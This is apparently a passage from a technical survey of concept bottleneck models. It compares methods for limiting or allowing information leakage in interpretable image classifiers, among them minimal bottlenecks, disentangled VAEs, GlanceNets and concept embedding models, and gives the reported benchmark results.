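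The targets also make corrections simpler, because a user who confirms a concept sets its representation to 3 without needing a percentile from the training data. A concept with several values, such as wing colour, gets one target per colour, so the model doesn't have to split it into yes-or-no questions. Almudévar and colleagues show in a toy example that such splitting can assign probabilities near 1 to several mutually exclusive values at once.

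To test for leakage, they withheld some attributes from the model and checked whether its representation still revealed them. They measured leakage as the share of the uncertainty about a withheld attribute that the representation removes beyond what the true concepts remove. In Shapes3D, a dataset of computer-drawn scenes, the task is to name an object's shape, the concepts are its colour and size, and the withheld attributes are the colours of the floor and wall. For CIFAR-10 they used 64 of 143 attributes as concepts, and for CUB they used 12 of 27 attribute groups.

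| Model | Shapes3D: surplus | Shapes3D: accuracy | CIFAR-10: surplus | CIFAR-10: accuracy | CUB: surplus | CUB: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 45.5% | 100% | 19.8% | 72.1% | 3.8% | 77.4% |
| Concept bottleneck | 18.1% | 100% | 18.5% | 73.8% | 3.8% | 77.6% |
| Stochastic | 21.8% | 29.7% | 18.3% | 62.3% | 3.6% | 73.5% |
| Minimal, low γ | 2.5% | 100% | 18.0% | 72.4% | 3.4% | 78.3% |
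| Minimal, medium γ | 0.2% | 32.2% | 18.1% | 70.8% | 2.8% | 77.4% |
| Minimal, high γ | 0.0% | 30.1% | 17.6% | 70.5% | 2.4% | 73.5% |

On the drawn scenes, the strict model removed all the surplus that the test can detect. Ordinary concept bottleneck models kept even information that was useless for the task. Their representations reduced the uncertainty about the scene's orientation by 20.6%, while those of the minimal models did not reduce it at all. The stochastic model's representation also held a large surplus, but its accuracy was low because its hard concepts kept most of that surplus from reaching the answer.

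The model with low γ had a surplus of only 2.5%, yet it classified every shape correctly, when the concepts support an accuracy of only about 30%. This is probably because the measure counts information about floor and wall colours but not about the shape itself, so a model can leak the answer directly and still score well.

The benefit was much smaller on photographs. Even the strictest setting lowered the surplus only from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on CUB. These drops are not far outside the variation between training runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing the surplus completely is difficult for varied images. Concept accuracy on CUB barely changed, from 96.3% to 95.8%, so the bottleneck removed little information about the concepts themselves.

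### Penalising leakage directly

Moreau and colleagues add a measure of task leakage to the training loss. For concept i, with true value c_i and predicted value ĉ_i, the loss is

L_leak = [ (I(ĉ_i; Y) − I(c_i; Y)) / H(Y) ]²

To calculate the mutual information, they place a small bell curve on each predicted value and add the curves up, once for all the examples and once for each class. The more the class curves differ from the overall curve, the more information the concept carries about the answer. Training can use the slope of these smooth curves, which it couldn't do if the values were sorted into bins. Because the loss is squared, it also penalises a concept that carries less information than its label. The loss's weight starts at zero and rises during training, so that the model learns to detect the concepts first.

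Moreau and colleagues combined this loss with a more flexible label predictor, a Kolmogorov-Arnold network. A linear f multiplies each concept by a fixed weight, so it can't capture cases where, for example, the evidence for "sport" may level off once "championships" is high enough. Joint training then distorts the concept value to compensate. The Kolmogorov-Arnold network instead learns a separate curve for each pair of concept and class, so a user can still see what each concept contributes.

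They tested the two changes separately on the news articles:

| Change | Concept error (RMSE) | Task leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible label predictor | 0.220 to 0.107 | 0.208 to 0.145 | about 98% throughout |
| Leakage loss | 0.170 to 0.158 | 0.279 to 0.075 | 98.18% to 97.97% |

The flexible predictor halved the concept error, and the leakage loss removed most of the task leakage. Inter-concept leakage fell too, although the loss doesn't target it. By the end of training, the values of "athletic performance" for technology, music and food articles had nearly merged.

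The loss evaluates one concept at a time. Two concepts can determine the answer together even when neither reveals anything alone, as in Yeh and colleagues' coin-flip example, and an encoder could store information in such a combination without penalty. The minimal model's penalty avoids this problem because it limits everything each representation holds about the image. The news labels are also similarity scores from pretrained networks, so a concept restricted to its label carries only what those networks scored. On the 15 bird species, the complete model performed worse than a network without a bottleneck, reaching 79.3% compared with 91.3%.

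### Limiting which concepts an answer can use

Models that take their concepts from CLIP have a different problem, because enough phrases of any kind recover most of CLIP's description of an image, as described above. Wang and Paschke respond with a concept flow model, which splits the decision into steps. It groups the classes into a tree by how similar their images are according to CLIP. At each branching point, the model chooses a branch using only that point's own small set of concepts. A photograph of a cat might go from "animal or vehicle" to "domesticated animals" to "cat". The probability of a class is the product of the probabilities along its path, adjusted by a learned factor.

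Arranging concepts in a tree keeps irrelevant ones from affecting the answer. In one example, a model with a flat list of concepts used "vehicle body paint" and "side doors" to recognise a cat. In the tree, those concepts belong to the vehicle branch and aren't used to tell a cat from a dog.

Wang and Paschke also give a proposition about leakage. Suppose that CLIP describes each image with d numbers and that a linear rule on those numbers can separate the classes. A flat model can then keep the classes separable with a number of random phrases proportional to d. In a tree with m branching points, each point uses only its own phrases, so each needs a number proportional to d and the whole tree needs a number proportional to m × d.

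The experiments support this. With 64 random phrases on CIFAR-10, a tree with four branching points reached about 75%, against 90% for the flat model. With about 60 phrases chosen for the task, the tree matched the flat model while using about 7 concepts per class instead of 58. So the phrases' meaning matters more in the tree than in the flat model. But 75% is a high score for random words on a ten-class problem, and when each branching point got as many phrases as the whole flat model, the tree did almost as well with random words as the flat model did. The tree limits how many values an answer can draw on, but it doesn't limit what each value contains. It also can't ensure that a concept is present in the image. In one of the paper's examples, the model detects "orange streaks" on a belted kingfisher that has none.

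*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* places a similar restriction on models with labelled concepts. An expert draws a graph of which concepts may influence other concepts or answers, and the network has only those connections. In a clothing task, "T-shirt" depends directly only on the concept "tops". Extra information in the other concepts can then reach that answer only through connections the graph allows, though a soft value for "tops" could still separate T-shirts from pullovers.

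Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, use decision trees to locate leakage. They first train a tree on the true yes-or-no concepts. Each leaf holds a group of examples that this tree can't divide further. They then try to extend each leaf with a second tree, which may also use the soft values of the concepts already on that path. The minimum group size stays the same, so any new split must come from information in the soft values. The reduction in entropy at the split measures the leakage in bits.

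In one example, the first tree can't separate red-bellied from red-headed woodpeckers. The extension separates them by checking whether the probability of "solid breast pattern" is below 70%. A user can accept that rule or stay with the leak-free answer. On a digit task, only three of the 15 paths needed an extension. Extending one of them raised its accuracy from 45% to 58% and leaked 0.23 bits. With a jointly trained encoder instead, the same path reached 81% accuracy and leaked 0.97 bits.

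Confining leakage in this way loses most of the accuracy that leakage adds. With 45 of the 112 CUB concepts, the leak-free tree identified 46.5% of the birds, the extended tree 47.4%, and a tree that could use the soft values freely 55.6%.

### The price in accuracy

A model that follows this view strictly has to lose accuracy when its concept set is incomplete. In the four-species example, if "black wing" is the only concept and holds only the 1 bit in its label, no label predictor can be right more than half the time. The largest measured drop was on MPI3D, an image dataset where the task is again to name an object's shape. The ordinary concept bottleneck model of Almudévar and colleagues scored 99.9%, and their strictest minimal model scored 24.9%. When the concepts are complete, the drop in accuracy can be small, as on the birds, where the autoregressive model scored one point below the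 best soft model.

Almudévar and colleagues reply that the loss "should not be viewed negatively". The strict model detects its concepts about as well as before, so the accuracy it lost must have come from information outside them. A user who read the list of concepts would have attributed the correct predictions that relied on this information to the wrong reasons. Havasi and colleagues make the more practical suggestion of putting the missing information in the side channel, so that the user can choose between a more accurate prediction that the concepts only partly explain and a less accurate one that they explain fully.

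The reply is convincing about explanations. The concepts in MPI3D never supported an accuracy of 99.9%, so a model that appeared to reach that accuracy through them was misleading. The reply is less convincing for a hospital that needs accurate predictions and can't afford more labels, and Espinosa Zarlenga defends leakage for such cases.

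## The view that concepts should match the separate factors behind the data

Another way to address leakage is to train the model to recover the few underlying factors that determine what an image looks like, such as an object's shape, size and position. On this view, a concept is interpretable when its value depends on only one of those factors. A value that depends only on wing colour can't also carry information that distinguishes a crow from a raven.

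Researchers call a representation with this property disentangled. The dSprites dataset is a useful example because a program drew its images from known factors. It has 737,280 black-and-white images, one for every combination of three shapes, six sizes, 40 rotations and 32 positions along each axis. Suppose a network describes each image with a handful of numbers. If enlarging the shape changes only one number, and nothing else changes that number, it can be labelled "size". Two numbers that both change whenever the shape is enlarged or rotated have no clear individual meaning.

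### Learning factors by reconstructing images

Most attempts to find such factors use a variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image into a short list of numbers, the code, and its decoder tries to rebuild the image from the code. For each coordinate of the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance σ², and the model draws the coordinate at random from the normal distribution they define. Training minimises

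reconstruction error + β × KL

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of the code and a fixed "prior", usually a set of independent normal distributions with mean 0 and variance 1. For one coordinate it comes to

½ (μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

A coordinate that ignores the image has mean 0 and variance 1 and adds no penalty. One with a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.1 adds a penalty of 2.7, so the model uses a coordinate only if it improves the reconstruction enough to outweigh its penalty. The original VAE has β = 1, and the β-VAE variant raises it. Because the coordinates of the prior are independent, researchers hoped that pushing the model towards the prior in such variants would sort separate factors into separate coordinates, without any concept labels.

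### Why unlabelled images cannot fix the axes

Suppose that images vary in two independent factors, size s and brightness b, and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Now define two mixtures:

r₁ = (s + b)/√2 and r₂ = (s − b)/√2

The mixtures r₁ and r₂ also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is ½(1 − 1) = 0, and jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent. Since s and b can be calculated from r₁ and r₂, a decoder that takes the mixtures as input can produce the same images with the same frequencies. The reconstructions and the fit to the prior are equally good, but enlarging the object now changes both coordinates. The images alone therefore give no basis for choosing one pair over the other.

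Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved the general case in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. For any two or more independent factors with a probability density, infinitely many reversible transformations leave the distribution unchanged while making every new coordinate depend on every old one. A code that disentangles the original factors is therefore entangled with respect to the transformed ones, and no one can tell from the images which factors are real. The factors are not identifiable, meaning the data do not determine them even if we ignore harmless changes such as reordering or rescaling.

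*A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the theorem also holds for uniform factors, which one can stretch into normal variables, rotate and squeeze back. It therefore doesn't depend on the symmetry of the normal distribution. More data doesn't help, since the theorem holds even with infinitely many images, according to *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020).

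Real images might still have some structure that helps a network find the right axes. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six VAE methods at six penalty strengths on seven datasets, with 50 random starts each. The random start and the penalty strength mattered more than the method, and the researchers found no way to identify the good models without labels. The penalties made the randomly drawn codes less correlated, but the means, which people normally use as the representation, generally became more correlated as the penalty grew.

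Labels make it possible to tell the right axes from rotated ones. In the example, r₁ has a correlation of only 0.71 with size, while the right axis has a correlation of 1. If rotation is the only ambiguity, only one angle is unknown, and a few images with size labels are enough to estimate it. Locatello and others later obtained disentangled codes with labels for a small percentage of the images, and Marconato and colleagues built a concept model on that result.

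### GlanceNets

Their model, called a GlanceNet, aims for alignment, which is stricter than disentanglement. A concept value is aligned with a factor if the factor alone determines the value, and the value only rises or only falls as the factor increases. Suppose a coordinate gave the six dSprites sizes, from smallest to largest, the values 3, 6, 1, 5, 2 and 4. It would be disentangled because it depends only on size, but a person couldn't guess how it would change as the shape grows. Alignment allows two coordinates to follow the same factor, since a person can trace both back to it.

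A GlanceNet is a VAE whose code z has two parts. The concept coordinates z_C feed a linear label predictor, and the remaining coordinates only help to rebuild the image, so that details nobody has named have somewhere to go. Training minimises

Σ [ −log p(x | z) − log p(y | z_C) + β KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | y)) ] + γ Σ Ω(z, c)

The first term penalises poor reconstructions and the second penalises wrong answers. The third pulls the encoder's distribution q(z | x) towards the prior. The last, Ω, is the usual penalty for wrong concepts, computed only on the images that have concept labels, which can be a small or separate set.

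A GlanceNet's prior gives each class its own normal distribution, whose centre serves as the class's prototype. This weakens the protection against leakage. The minimal model of Almudévar and colleagues pulls crows and ravens towards the same target for "black wing", but a GlanceNet can place their prototypes apart, so its prior doesn't discourage a gap between the two species.

Marconato and colleagues compared GlanceNets with ordinary concept bottleneck models on dSprites, MPI3D and CelebA (a collection of celebrity photographs). They supplied concept labels for 1% to 100% of the training images. To measure alignment, they fitted a linear regression from the concept values to the true factors and calculated DCI disentanglement from how widely its weights were spread. This score is 1 when each concept value helps to predict only one factor.

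GlanceNets scored higher in 13 of the 15 comparisons, with about the same task accuracy in 14. The lead reached 15 percentage points on dSprites and was about 8 on CelebA with all the labels. Both kinds of model reached very high alignment on the two artificial datasets with just 1% of the labels, but did poorly on the photographs with so few. CelebA doesn't contain every combination of its attributes, and the researchers used only the ten attributes that ordinary concept bottleneck models could fit well.

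Marconato and colleagues also attribute leakage to a failure on unfamiliar inputs, which occurs when factors that stayed nearly fixed during training start to vary at test time. In the digit experiment described earlier, the encoder was trained only on 4s and 5s, so nothing determined how it should respond to a 3. They propose detecting such inputs and leaving them unclassified. A GlanceNet rejects an image if its code is too far from every class prototype, or if the decoder reconstructs it too poorly. Marconato and colleagues set both thresholds so that about 95% of the training images pass. The model rejects a 3 because its code is far from the prototypes for 4 and 5, and an 8 because its reconstruction is poor.

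They tested this on the digits and on a dSprites task where the shapes have nearly the same position throughout training and the model must later classify them by position. They measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − ½|, so 0% means guessing and 100% means every answer is right.

| Task | Concept bottleneck | GlanceNet without rejection | GlanceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even digit | 28% | 30% | 2% |
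| Position of a shape | 80% | 98% | close to 0% |

Without rejection, GlanceNets leaked more than the ordinary models. With it, they rejected about 85% of the digits and gave them random labels. Guessing on 85% of the images would reduce a leakage of 30% to about 4.5%, so rejection accounts for nearly all of the improvement. The concept values still contain the leaked information. Rejection helps with inputs unlike the training data, but it can't stop a model from separating crows from ravens, because both appear in the training data.

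### Passing names from a person to a model

GlanceNets rely on the assumption that some of the factors behind the data are themselves concepts that people understand. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) drops this assumption and separates the factors that cause an image from the concepts a person uses to describe it. For example, biological processes inside the tree make an apple look ripe, but most people would describe the apple as red without knowing about those processes. A model's concepts should therefore align with a particular person's vocabulary, which may differ between a doctor and a patient.

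To define alignment in this setting, they imagine a person with one knob for each concept and a display of the model's values. The person turns the "size" knob and watches the display. If a value moves only with that knob, and moves steadily in one direction, the person can safely call it "size". The first condition is equivalent to disentanglement. GlanceNets also require the second, but here it must hold on average over any noise.

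The framework also defines leakage, using a label that depends only on factors the concepts are not supposed to represent. Those factors are set independently of everything else. Leakage is how much better the best predictor of the label does with the concept values than without them. Without that independence, even a perfect "black wing" value would count as leaking tail colour if the two colours were correlated. Marconato and colleagues prove that aligned concepts have zero leakage in this sense. They also state the converse, that zero leakage means the concepts hold no information about the other factors, but this doesn't follow, because the concept values could hold information about those factors that the label doesn't use.

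Marconato and colleagues therefore disagree with Havasi and colleagues, who blamed soft values for "fur" and "tail" for the leakage between cats and dogs. They argue that if the value for "fur" varies only with the fur, it can be a real number and still reveal nothing about the species-specific factors. In their view, leakage comes from mixing factors, so rounding the values does not address the cause. They assume, however, that those other factors can change independently of fur and tail.

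Two extensions make the definition less rigid. First, a model may mix concepts within a group if a person can follow the mixture, as when it stores a position as a distance and an angle, but it should not mix unrelated concepts such as "nose shape" and "sky colour". Second, concepts may influence one another. Heating a piece of metal changes its colour, so changing the temperature should change the model's values for both, while changing the colour directly should leave the temperature value alone. If the model has its own causal links between concepts, they must produce the same results as the person's.

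### Whitening and orthogonality

A simpler way to separate concepts is to make their values uncorrelated. Concept whitening, which Chen, Bei and Rudin introduced in 2020, adds a layer to an image network that shifts and rescales its activations so that each has variance 1 and every pair has covariance 0. Any rotation of these values is also uncorrelated, so the choice of rotation is left open, as in the example of size and brightness. The method uses labelled examples to choose a rotation in which images showing a concept score highly on that concept's axis.

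Mahinpei and colleagues objected that uncorrelated concepts can still share information, and in their toy problem decorrelating the values did not stop leakage. Correlation measures only linear relationships. Suppose one value is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability and another is its square. Their covariance is 0, but the first value determines the second and so provides all 0.92 bits of its entropy. A nonlinear label predictor could use that information.

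Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou (2023), in *Auxiliary Losses for Learning Generalizable Concept-based Models*, use a training penalty instead. Their concept orthogonal loss applies to the layer from which the model predicts all its concepts. Let q_i be that layer's output for image i. The loss is

(1 − d₁) + λ|d₂|

Here d₁ sums the cosine similarities between pairs of images with the same label for a concept, and d₂ sums them for pairs with different labels. The vectors for two images should point in the same direction if their labels match and be at right angles if they don't.

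With the loss, the concept accuracy of a joint model on CUB rose from 93.2% to 96.4%. Sheth and Ebrahimi Kahou also trained a version of their own model that rounds its concepts. Its task accuracy was only 0.9 points lower (83.2% against 84.1%), which they take as a sign of little leakage. Neither result shows that the concepts are separate. The loss compares images with each other, not concepts such as "black wing" and "black tail". With species-level labels, it also pulls photographs of the same species together most strongly, so the gain in concept accuracy may come from recognising the species. The researchers list their reliance on accuracy to judge leakage as a limitation.

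### What reconstruction rewards

Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) compared the VAE approach with training a concept bottleneck model on concept labels in *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, using the dSprites and Shapes3D datasets. Their VAE learned from pairs of images that differ in only a few factors, and a separate classifier then predicted the concepts from its latent code. Both approaches needed labels for almost 40% of the training images to exceed 60% average concept accuracy, but the concept bottleneck model used its labels more efficiently.

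This result is far less encouraging than the GlanceNet result with 1% of the labels. The two studies measured different things, which may explain part of the difference. A code can represent size and rotation on separate axes and still be too imprecise to distinguish 40 rotations.

Kazhdan and colleagues also found that VAEs favour "loud" concepts, those that change many pixels. When the shapes moved across a wide area, the VAE became much worse at learning the three other concepts, while the concept bottleneck model was much less affected. The bias arises because VAEs are trained to reconstruct images, and an error in position makes more pixels wrong than an error in shape. This is a problem for medical images, where a small bone spur can matter more than the overall brightness of the x-ray.

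In *Structural Causality-based Generalizable Concept Discovery Models*, Sinha, Xiong and Zhang (2024) object to treating factors as concepts. A useful concept for finding hearts in the left half of a picture combines shape with horizontal position. If the task changes to finding hearts in the top half, the factors stay the same, but the useful concept combines shape with vertical position. Sinha and colleagues therefore learn the factors first, using labels for them, and then learn a matrix that combines them into concepts for each task. This makes the concepts more useful, but a person has to understand each combination.

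### When real concepts are correlated

The prior of a standard VAE assumes independent factors, but real concepts are rarely independent. Suppose the darkness of a bird's wing and the darkness of its tail each have variance 1, with a correlation of 0.8. Their sum and difference, each divided by √2, are uncorrelated and have variances of 1.8 and 0.2. If the values are normal, the sum and difference fit the independent prior exactly after rescaling, while using the true factors adds −½ ln(1 − 0.8²), or about 0.51, to the average penalty. The pressure towards independence, which was meant to separate the true factors, therefore favours mixing them into overall darkness and the contrast between wing and tail.

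Concept labels have the opposite effect, and which effect is stronger depends on the weights β and γ. A GlanceNet's class-specific prior also gives some protection, because it allows for correlations that arise from the class. If wing and tail color match only because some species are dark all over, separate prototypes can account for the match.

Causal representation learning drops the assumption that the factors are independent and allows them to influence one another. It avoids the impossibility theorem by using extra information, such as the order of video frames or the actions taken between them. The variables it recovers are still unnamed and in an unknown order, and each may be a distorted version of its factor.

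Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, work out how many labels it takes to match these variables to concepts. For each concept, they fit a regression that predicts its label from all the learned variables. The fit minimises

(1/n) ‖C − Φβ‖² + λ√p Σ_j ‖β_j‖

Here C holds the n labels, Φ holds p features of each variable, and β_j holds the weights on variable j. The penalty acts on each variable's weights as a group, so it tends to drop whole variables and keep the one that matters. The method then assigns each concept a different variable, choosing the assignment with the largest total weight.

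Fokkema and colleagues prove that this finds the right match with high probability, given enough labels. The number of labels required grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables. But the proof requires every correlation between variables to be below 1/14, or about 0.07, which would exclude the wing and tail. Its estimate of how many labels are needed is also conservative. With ten variables, one feature each, correlations below 0.036 and noise a tenth the size of the true weight, the formula gives about 2,500 labels for a 95% chance of matching them all correctly.

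In experiments the method did better than that, and in a toy problem it still worked when the correlations were quite high. The table shows how often the linear version chose the wrong variable on a simulated time series with ten causally linked variables and on rendered 3D objects. DMS-VAE, iVAE and CITRIS-VAE are existing methods for learning the variables.

| Data and method | Wrong, 20 labels | Wrong, 100 labels | Wrong, 1,000 labels | R² with 10,000 labels |
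|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time series, DMS-VAE | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77 |
| Time series, iVAE | 41% | 20% | 2% | 0.28 |
| 3D objects, CITRIS-VAE | 34% | 3% | 0% | 0.44 |
| 3D objects, iVAE | 24% | 0% | 0% | 0.48 |

The last column shows the limits of the guarantee. It gives R², the share of a concept's variation that the matched variable explains. On the time series, iVAE's variables are all matched correctly, yet they explain only 28% of the variation in their concepts. The theorem assumes that an earlier step has recovered the factors perfectly, and on these data that step hadn't done so. A neural network that Fokkema and colleagues used for comparison often matched the variables equally well and usually predicted the concepts better, but took about 100 times as long to compute.

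### Separate concepts and what the answer depends on

Even perfectly separated concepts are of little use to a reader if the model's answer depends on the wrong ones. Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, tested this on models that steer a simulated aircraft as it follows another. The concepts are "lead pursuit", "lag pursuit", "climb" and "dive", and exactly two are present at any time. They took similar flight situations with one label changed, swapped concept values between them, and measured how much each concept's value changed the steering command. These effects are all on the model's output, not on anything in the world.

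CW-Net, an earlier design that uses one number per concept, had a DCI disentanglement of 0.998 and predicted its concepts well, with 91% accuracy on the pursuit pair and 98% on the climb pair. But the concepts that were present accounted for only 50% of the effect, the share expected if all four contributed equally. A pilot who read "climb" as the reason for a command would often be wrong. iVAE had a perfect disentanglement score of 1.000, and its present concepts accounted for 47.6% of the effect, though this comparison is weaker because iVAE predicted the concepts no better than chance.

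Rountree and colleagues propose a model, CCW-Net, that raises the share to 94.5%. It represents each concept as a vector whose length shows whether the concept is present, so the vector for an absent concept shrinks towards zero and contributes almost nothing. Additional losses require that changing an absent concept does not affect the output, that the present concepts together reproduce the expert's action, and that their contributions are additive. Without these losses the share was still 88.1%, so most of the improvement comes from the architecture. The same architecture reached 91.3% on CUB, against 41.6% for an ordinary concept bottleneck model, although the researchers had used about 80% of the test photographs to fine-tune the underlying network.

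Concepts can hold more than their labels say even when the share is high. On the aircraft task, the measure records how far "lead pursuit" moves the command while its own label stays the same and another label changes. A concept limited to its label wouldn't move the command at all. CCW-Net gives each concept 16 numbers on this task so that the numbers can also encode how the concept is expressed. Almudévar and colleagues would count that extra information as surplus. Whether absent concepts should have no influence is also debatable, since the lack of a hooked beak is good evidence about a bird's species.

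Even readers who reject that criterion have reason not to rely on disentanglement alone. In another test, Rountree and colleagues added a placebo concept to the aircraft model. The placebo accounted for 98% of the effect when they trained without the additional losses and 28% when they trained with them. Both versions had a DCI disentanglement of 0.999 and nearly identical concept accuracy, so a developer who checked only those two figures would have missed the difference.

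## The view that extra information is needed and can be kept apart

Strict bottlenecks and disentangled factors are both meant to produce concepts that carry no information beyond what their names describe. In a position paper for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference, Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a model held to that standard will often be too inaccurate to use, because real datasets rarely label every concept a task needs. One of the paper's examples is a model that has to recognise reptiles without labels for "scales".

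In an invented version, four animals are equally common. Lizards and salamanders have legs, while snakes and caecilians (a group of amphibians) don't. Lizards and snakes have scales, and the other two have smooth skin. If annotators label only "legs", the label supplies 1 of the 2 bits needed to name the animal, as "black wing" did for the four bird species. A model that uses nothing else can't tell reptiles from amphibians at all. The photographs show the skin, so the image still holds 1 bit about the answer once the concept is known: I(Y; X | C) = 1.

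A model can recover that bit only by passing the label predictor something that the true labels don't contain, which is task leakage. Researchers therefore have to allow some leakage or accept that concept models are unsuitable for most real tasks. Espinosa Zarlenga chooses to allow leakage, on the assumption that people won't give up much accuracy for interpretability, and cites user studies in support. Generating concepts with pretrained models doesn't remove the problem, since the resulting concept models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. They also need concepts that can be put into words and a pretrained model that covers the subject area.

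### The cost of missing concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga trained soft concept bottleneck models on CUB with different numbers of concepts. Missing concepts lowered accuracy most in models that limit task leakage, such as independently trained ones. With 22 of the 112 concepts, an independent model identified only 47.6% of the birds.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) compared several designs on CUB and Animals with Attributes 2 (AwA2), which has photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 concepts. They trained each model once with all the concepts and once with a random selection of them.

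| Model | CUB, all concepts | CUB, a quarter | AwA2, all concepts | AwA2, a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 71.2% | 71.4% | 89.2% | 89.3% |
| Concept bottleneck, joint | 71.0% | 56.5% | 87.5% | 76.3% |
| Hybrid | 73.7% | 72.1% | 88.2% | 89.4% |
| Concept embedding | 76.7% | 74.4% | 91.1% | 90.1% |

The joint bottleneck lost 15 points on the birds and 11 on the animals. It could leak extra information, but a single number tied to a label can carry little beyond that label. The last two designs, described below, have more room for extra information and lost at most about two points.

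Deleting concepts at random is an artificial way to make a concept set incomplete, but real concept sets may be worse, judging by CUB's per-image labels.

### Two vectors for each concept

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, replaced each concept's single number with vectors. An image network first turns the photograph into a list of numbers h. For each concept i, two small layers then turn h into two vectors, one for the concept being present and one for it being absent:

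v_i⁺ = a(W_i⁺ h + b_i⁺) and v_i⁻ = a(W_i⁻ h + b_i⁻)

Here W and b are learned weights and a is a simple nonlinear function. A scoring function reads both vectors and outputs the probability p_i that the concept is present. The model mixes the vectors in that proportion:

v_i = p_i v_i⁺ + (1 − p_i) v_i⁻

A linear label predictor receives every concept's mixed vector. With 16 numbers per vector, a model with 112 concepts passes 1,792 numbers to the predictor. Training minimises the usual joint loss, with the concept penalty applied to the probabilities p_i.

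Both vectors depend on the photograph, so they can carry information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose one of the 16 numbers for "legs" is 2 in the "present" vector and 0 in the "absent" one, and another is 1.5 in both vectors if the skin is scaly and 0 if it is smooth. For a lizard with p = 0.9, the mixture contains 1.8 and 1.5, and for a salamander with the same p it contains 1.8 and 0. The label predictor can identify all four animals from these two numbers, although the user sees only the probability of legs.

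A user corrects a concept by setting p_i to 1 or 0, which selects one of the two vectors. If the model has given a snake a 0.9 probability of having legs, setting that probability to 0 changes the first number to 0 and leaves the second at 1.5, so the answer becomes "snake". In an ordinary soft model, the same correction would erase any other information the value held.

A label predictor trained only on mixtures might not respond well to such a switch. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues therefore use a technique they call RandInt, which randomly sets each p_i to its true value with probability 0.25 for each training example. If the concept is present, the mixture becomes v_i⁺ alone, so training on the error in the final answer adjusts only the "present" vector. This trains each vector to represent its own state. Higher probabilities slightly reduced accuracy.

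One of the paper's artificial tasks shows that the vectors supply information missing from the concept labels. Each example contains two random arrows on a plane, and the task is to decide whether they point less than 90 degrees apart. The two concepts record only which side of a fixed line each arrow points to. Predictions from those labels alone can be at most 75% accurate, but the concept embedding model reached 97%.

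In another task, the extra information in the vectors made up for a weak label predictor. The answer is "yes" if exactly one of two concepts is present, so the concepts are complete. A soft bottleneck still got only 51% because no linear rule can compute that answer, while the concept embedding model got 99%. A more flexible label predictor would have removed the need for the extra information.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also trained a model on 28 CUB concepts and used linear classifiers to predict the other 84 from its vectors. The classifiers were right 94.3% of the time, only a few points more often than if they had always answered "absent". The researchers present the accuracy as evidence that the vectors capture meaning well, but those who want concepts to carry only their labels would call it inter-concept leakage. Photographs with similar vectors for "white wings" tended to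 show birds of the same species, which is a sign of task leakage. In *Measuring What Matters*, a concept embedding model had nearly twice the leakage of an ordinary concept bottleneck model.

### Side channels next to the concepts

Hybrid models keep one number per concept and add unlabelled units beside them. The label predictor receives both, and only the error in the final answer trains the extra units. Mahinpei and colleagues tried this with a single extra unit, but later versions use hundreds. Residual models instead add the extra information at the end, by summing scores computed from the concepts and scores computed from the image. In both designs, correcting a concept does not change the extra units or the image scores.

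Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, show that all these designs have the same form:

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x) p(z | x) p(y | c, z)

The sum runs over the possible values of the concepts c and the side channel z. In a concept embedding model, z is the set of vectors. In a concept memory reasoner, z selects which of several learned logic rules to apply to the concepts. Each rule is readable, but the choice of rule can still carry unnamed information about the image.

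The usual training loss doesn't restrict a side channel to information the concepts lack. In the animal task, the side channel could record the animal's name as well as its skin. The label predictor could then ignore "legs", and correcting that concept would not change the predicted label.

In a later model called MixCEM, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues separate the two kinds of information more clearly. Each concept has a "present" and an "absent" vector that are the same for every photograph, and the model adds an image-specific vector to each:

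v_i = fixed vector + (1 − H(p_i)) × image-specific vector

H(p_i) is the entropy of the concept prediction in bits. The image-specific part is used at 92% of its strength when the probability is 0.99, at 53% when it is 0.9, and not at all when it is 0.5. Concept predictions tend to be less certain on unfamiliar or noisy photographs, so the model relies less on unnamed information when that information is most likely to mislead. An additional loss trains the label predictor to make predictions from the fixed vectors alone, using the true labels to select between them.

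### Benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Split the representation of concept i into a part C̄_i that a correction changes and a residual R_i that it leaves alone. Let R stand for all the residuals together, C_−i for the true labels of the other concepts, and Ĉ_−i for their representations. The conditions are:

Sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

Localization: I(Y; C̄_i | R_i, Ĉ_−i) ≈ I(Y; C_i | C_−i)

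Sufficiency means that, once the concepts are known, the residuals carry as much information about the answer as the whole image does. Localization means that the correctable part of a concept adds as much information to the rest of the bottleneck as its true label adds to the other true labels.

In the animal task, a residual that records the skin meets both conditions. It supplies the missing bit, and "legs" still adds another bit. A residual that records the animal's name is also sufficient, but "legs" adds nothing to it, so localization fails.

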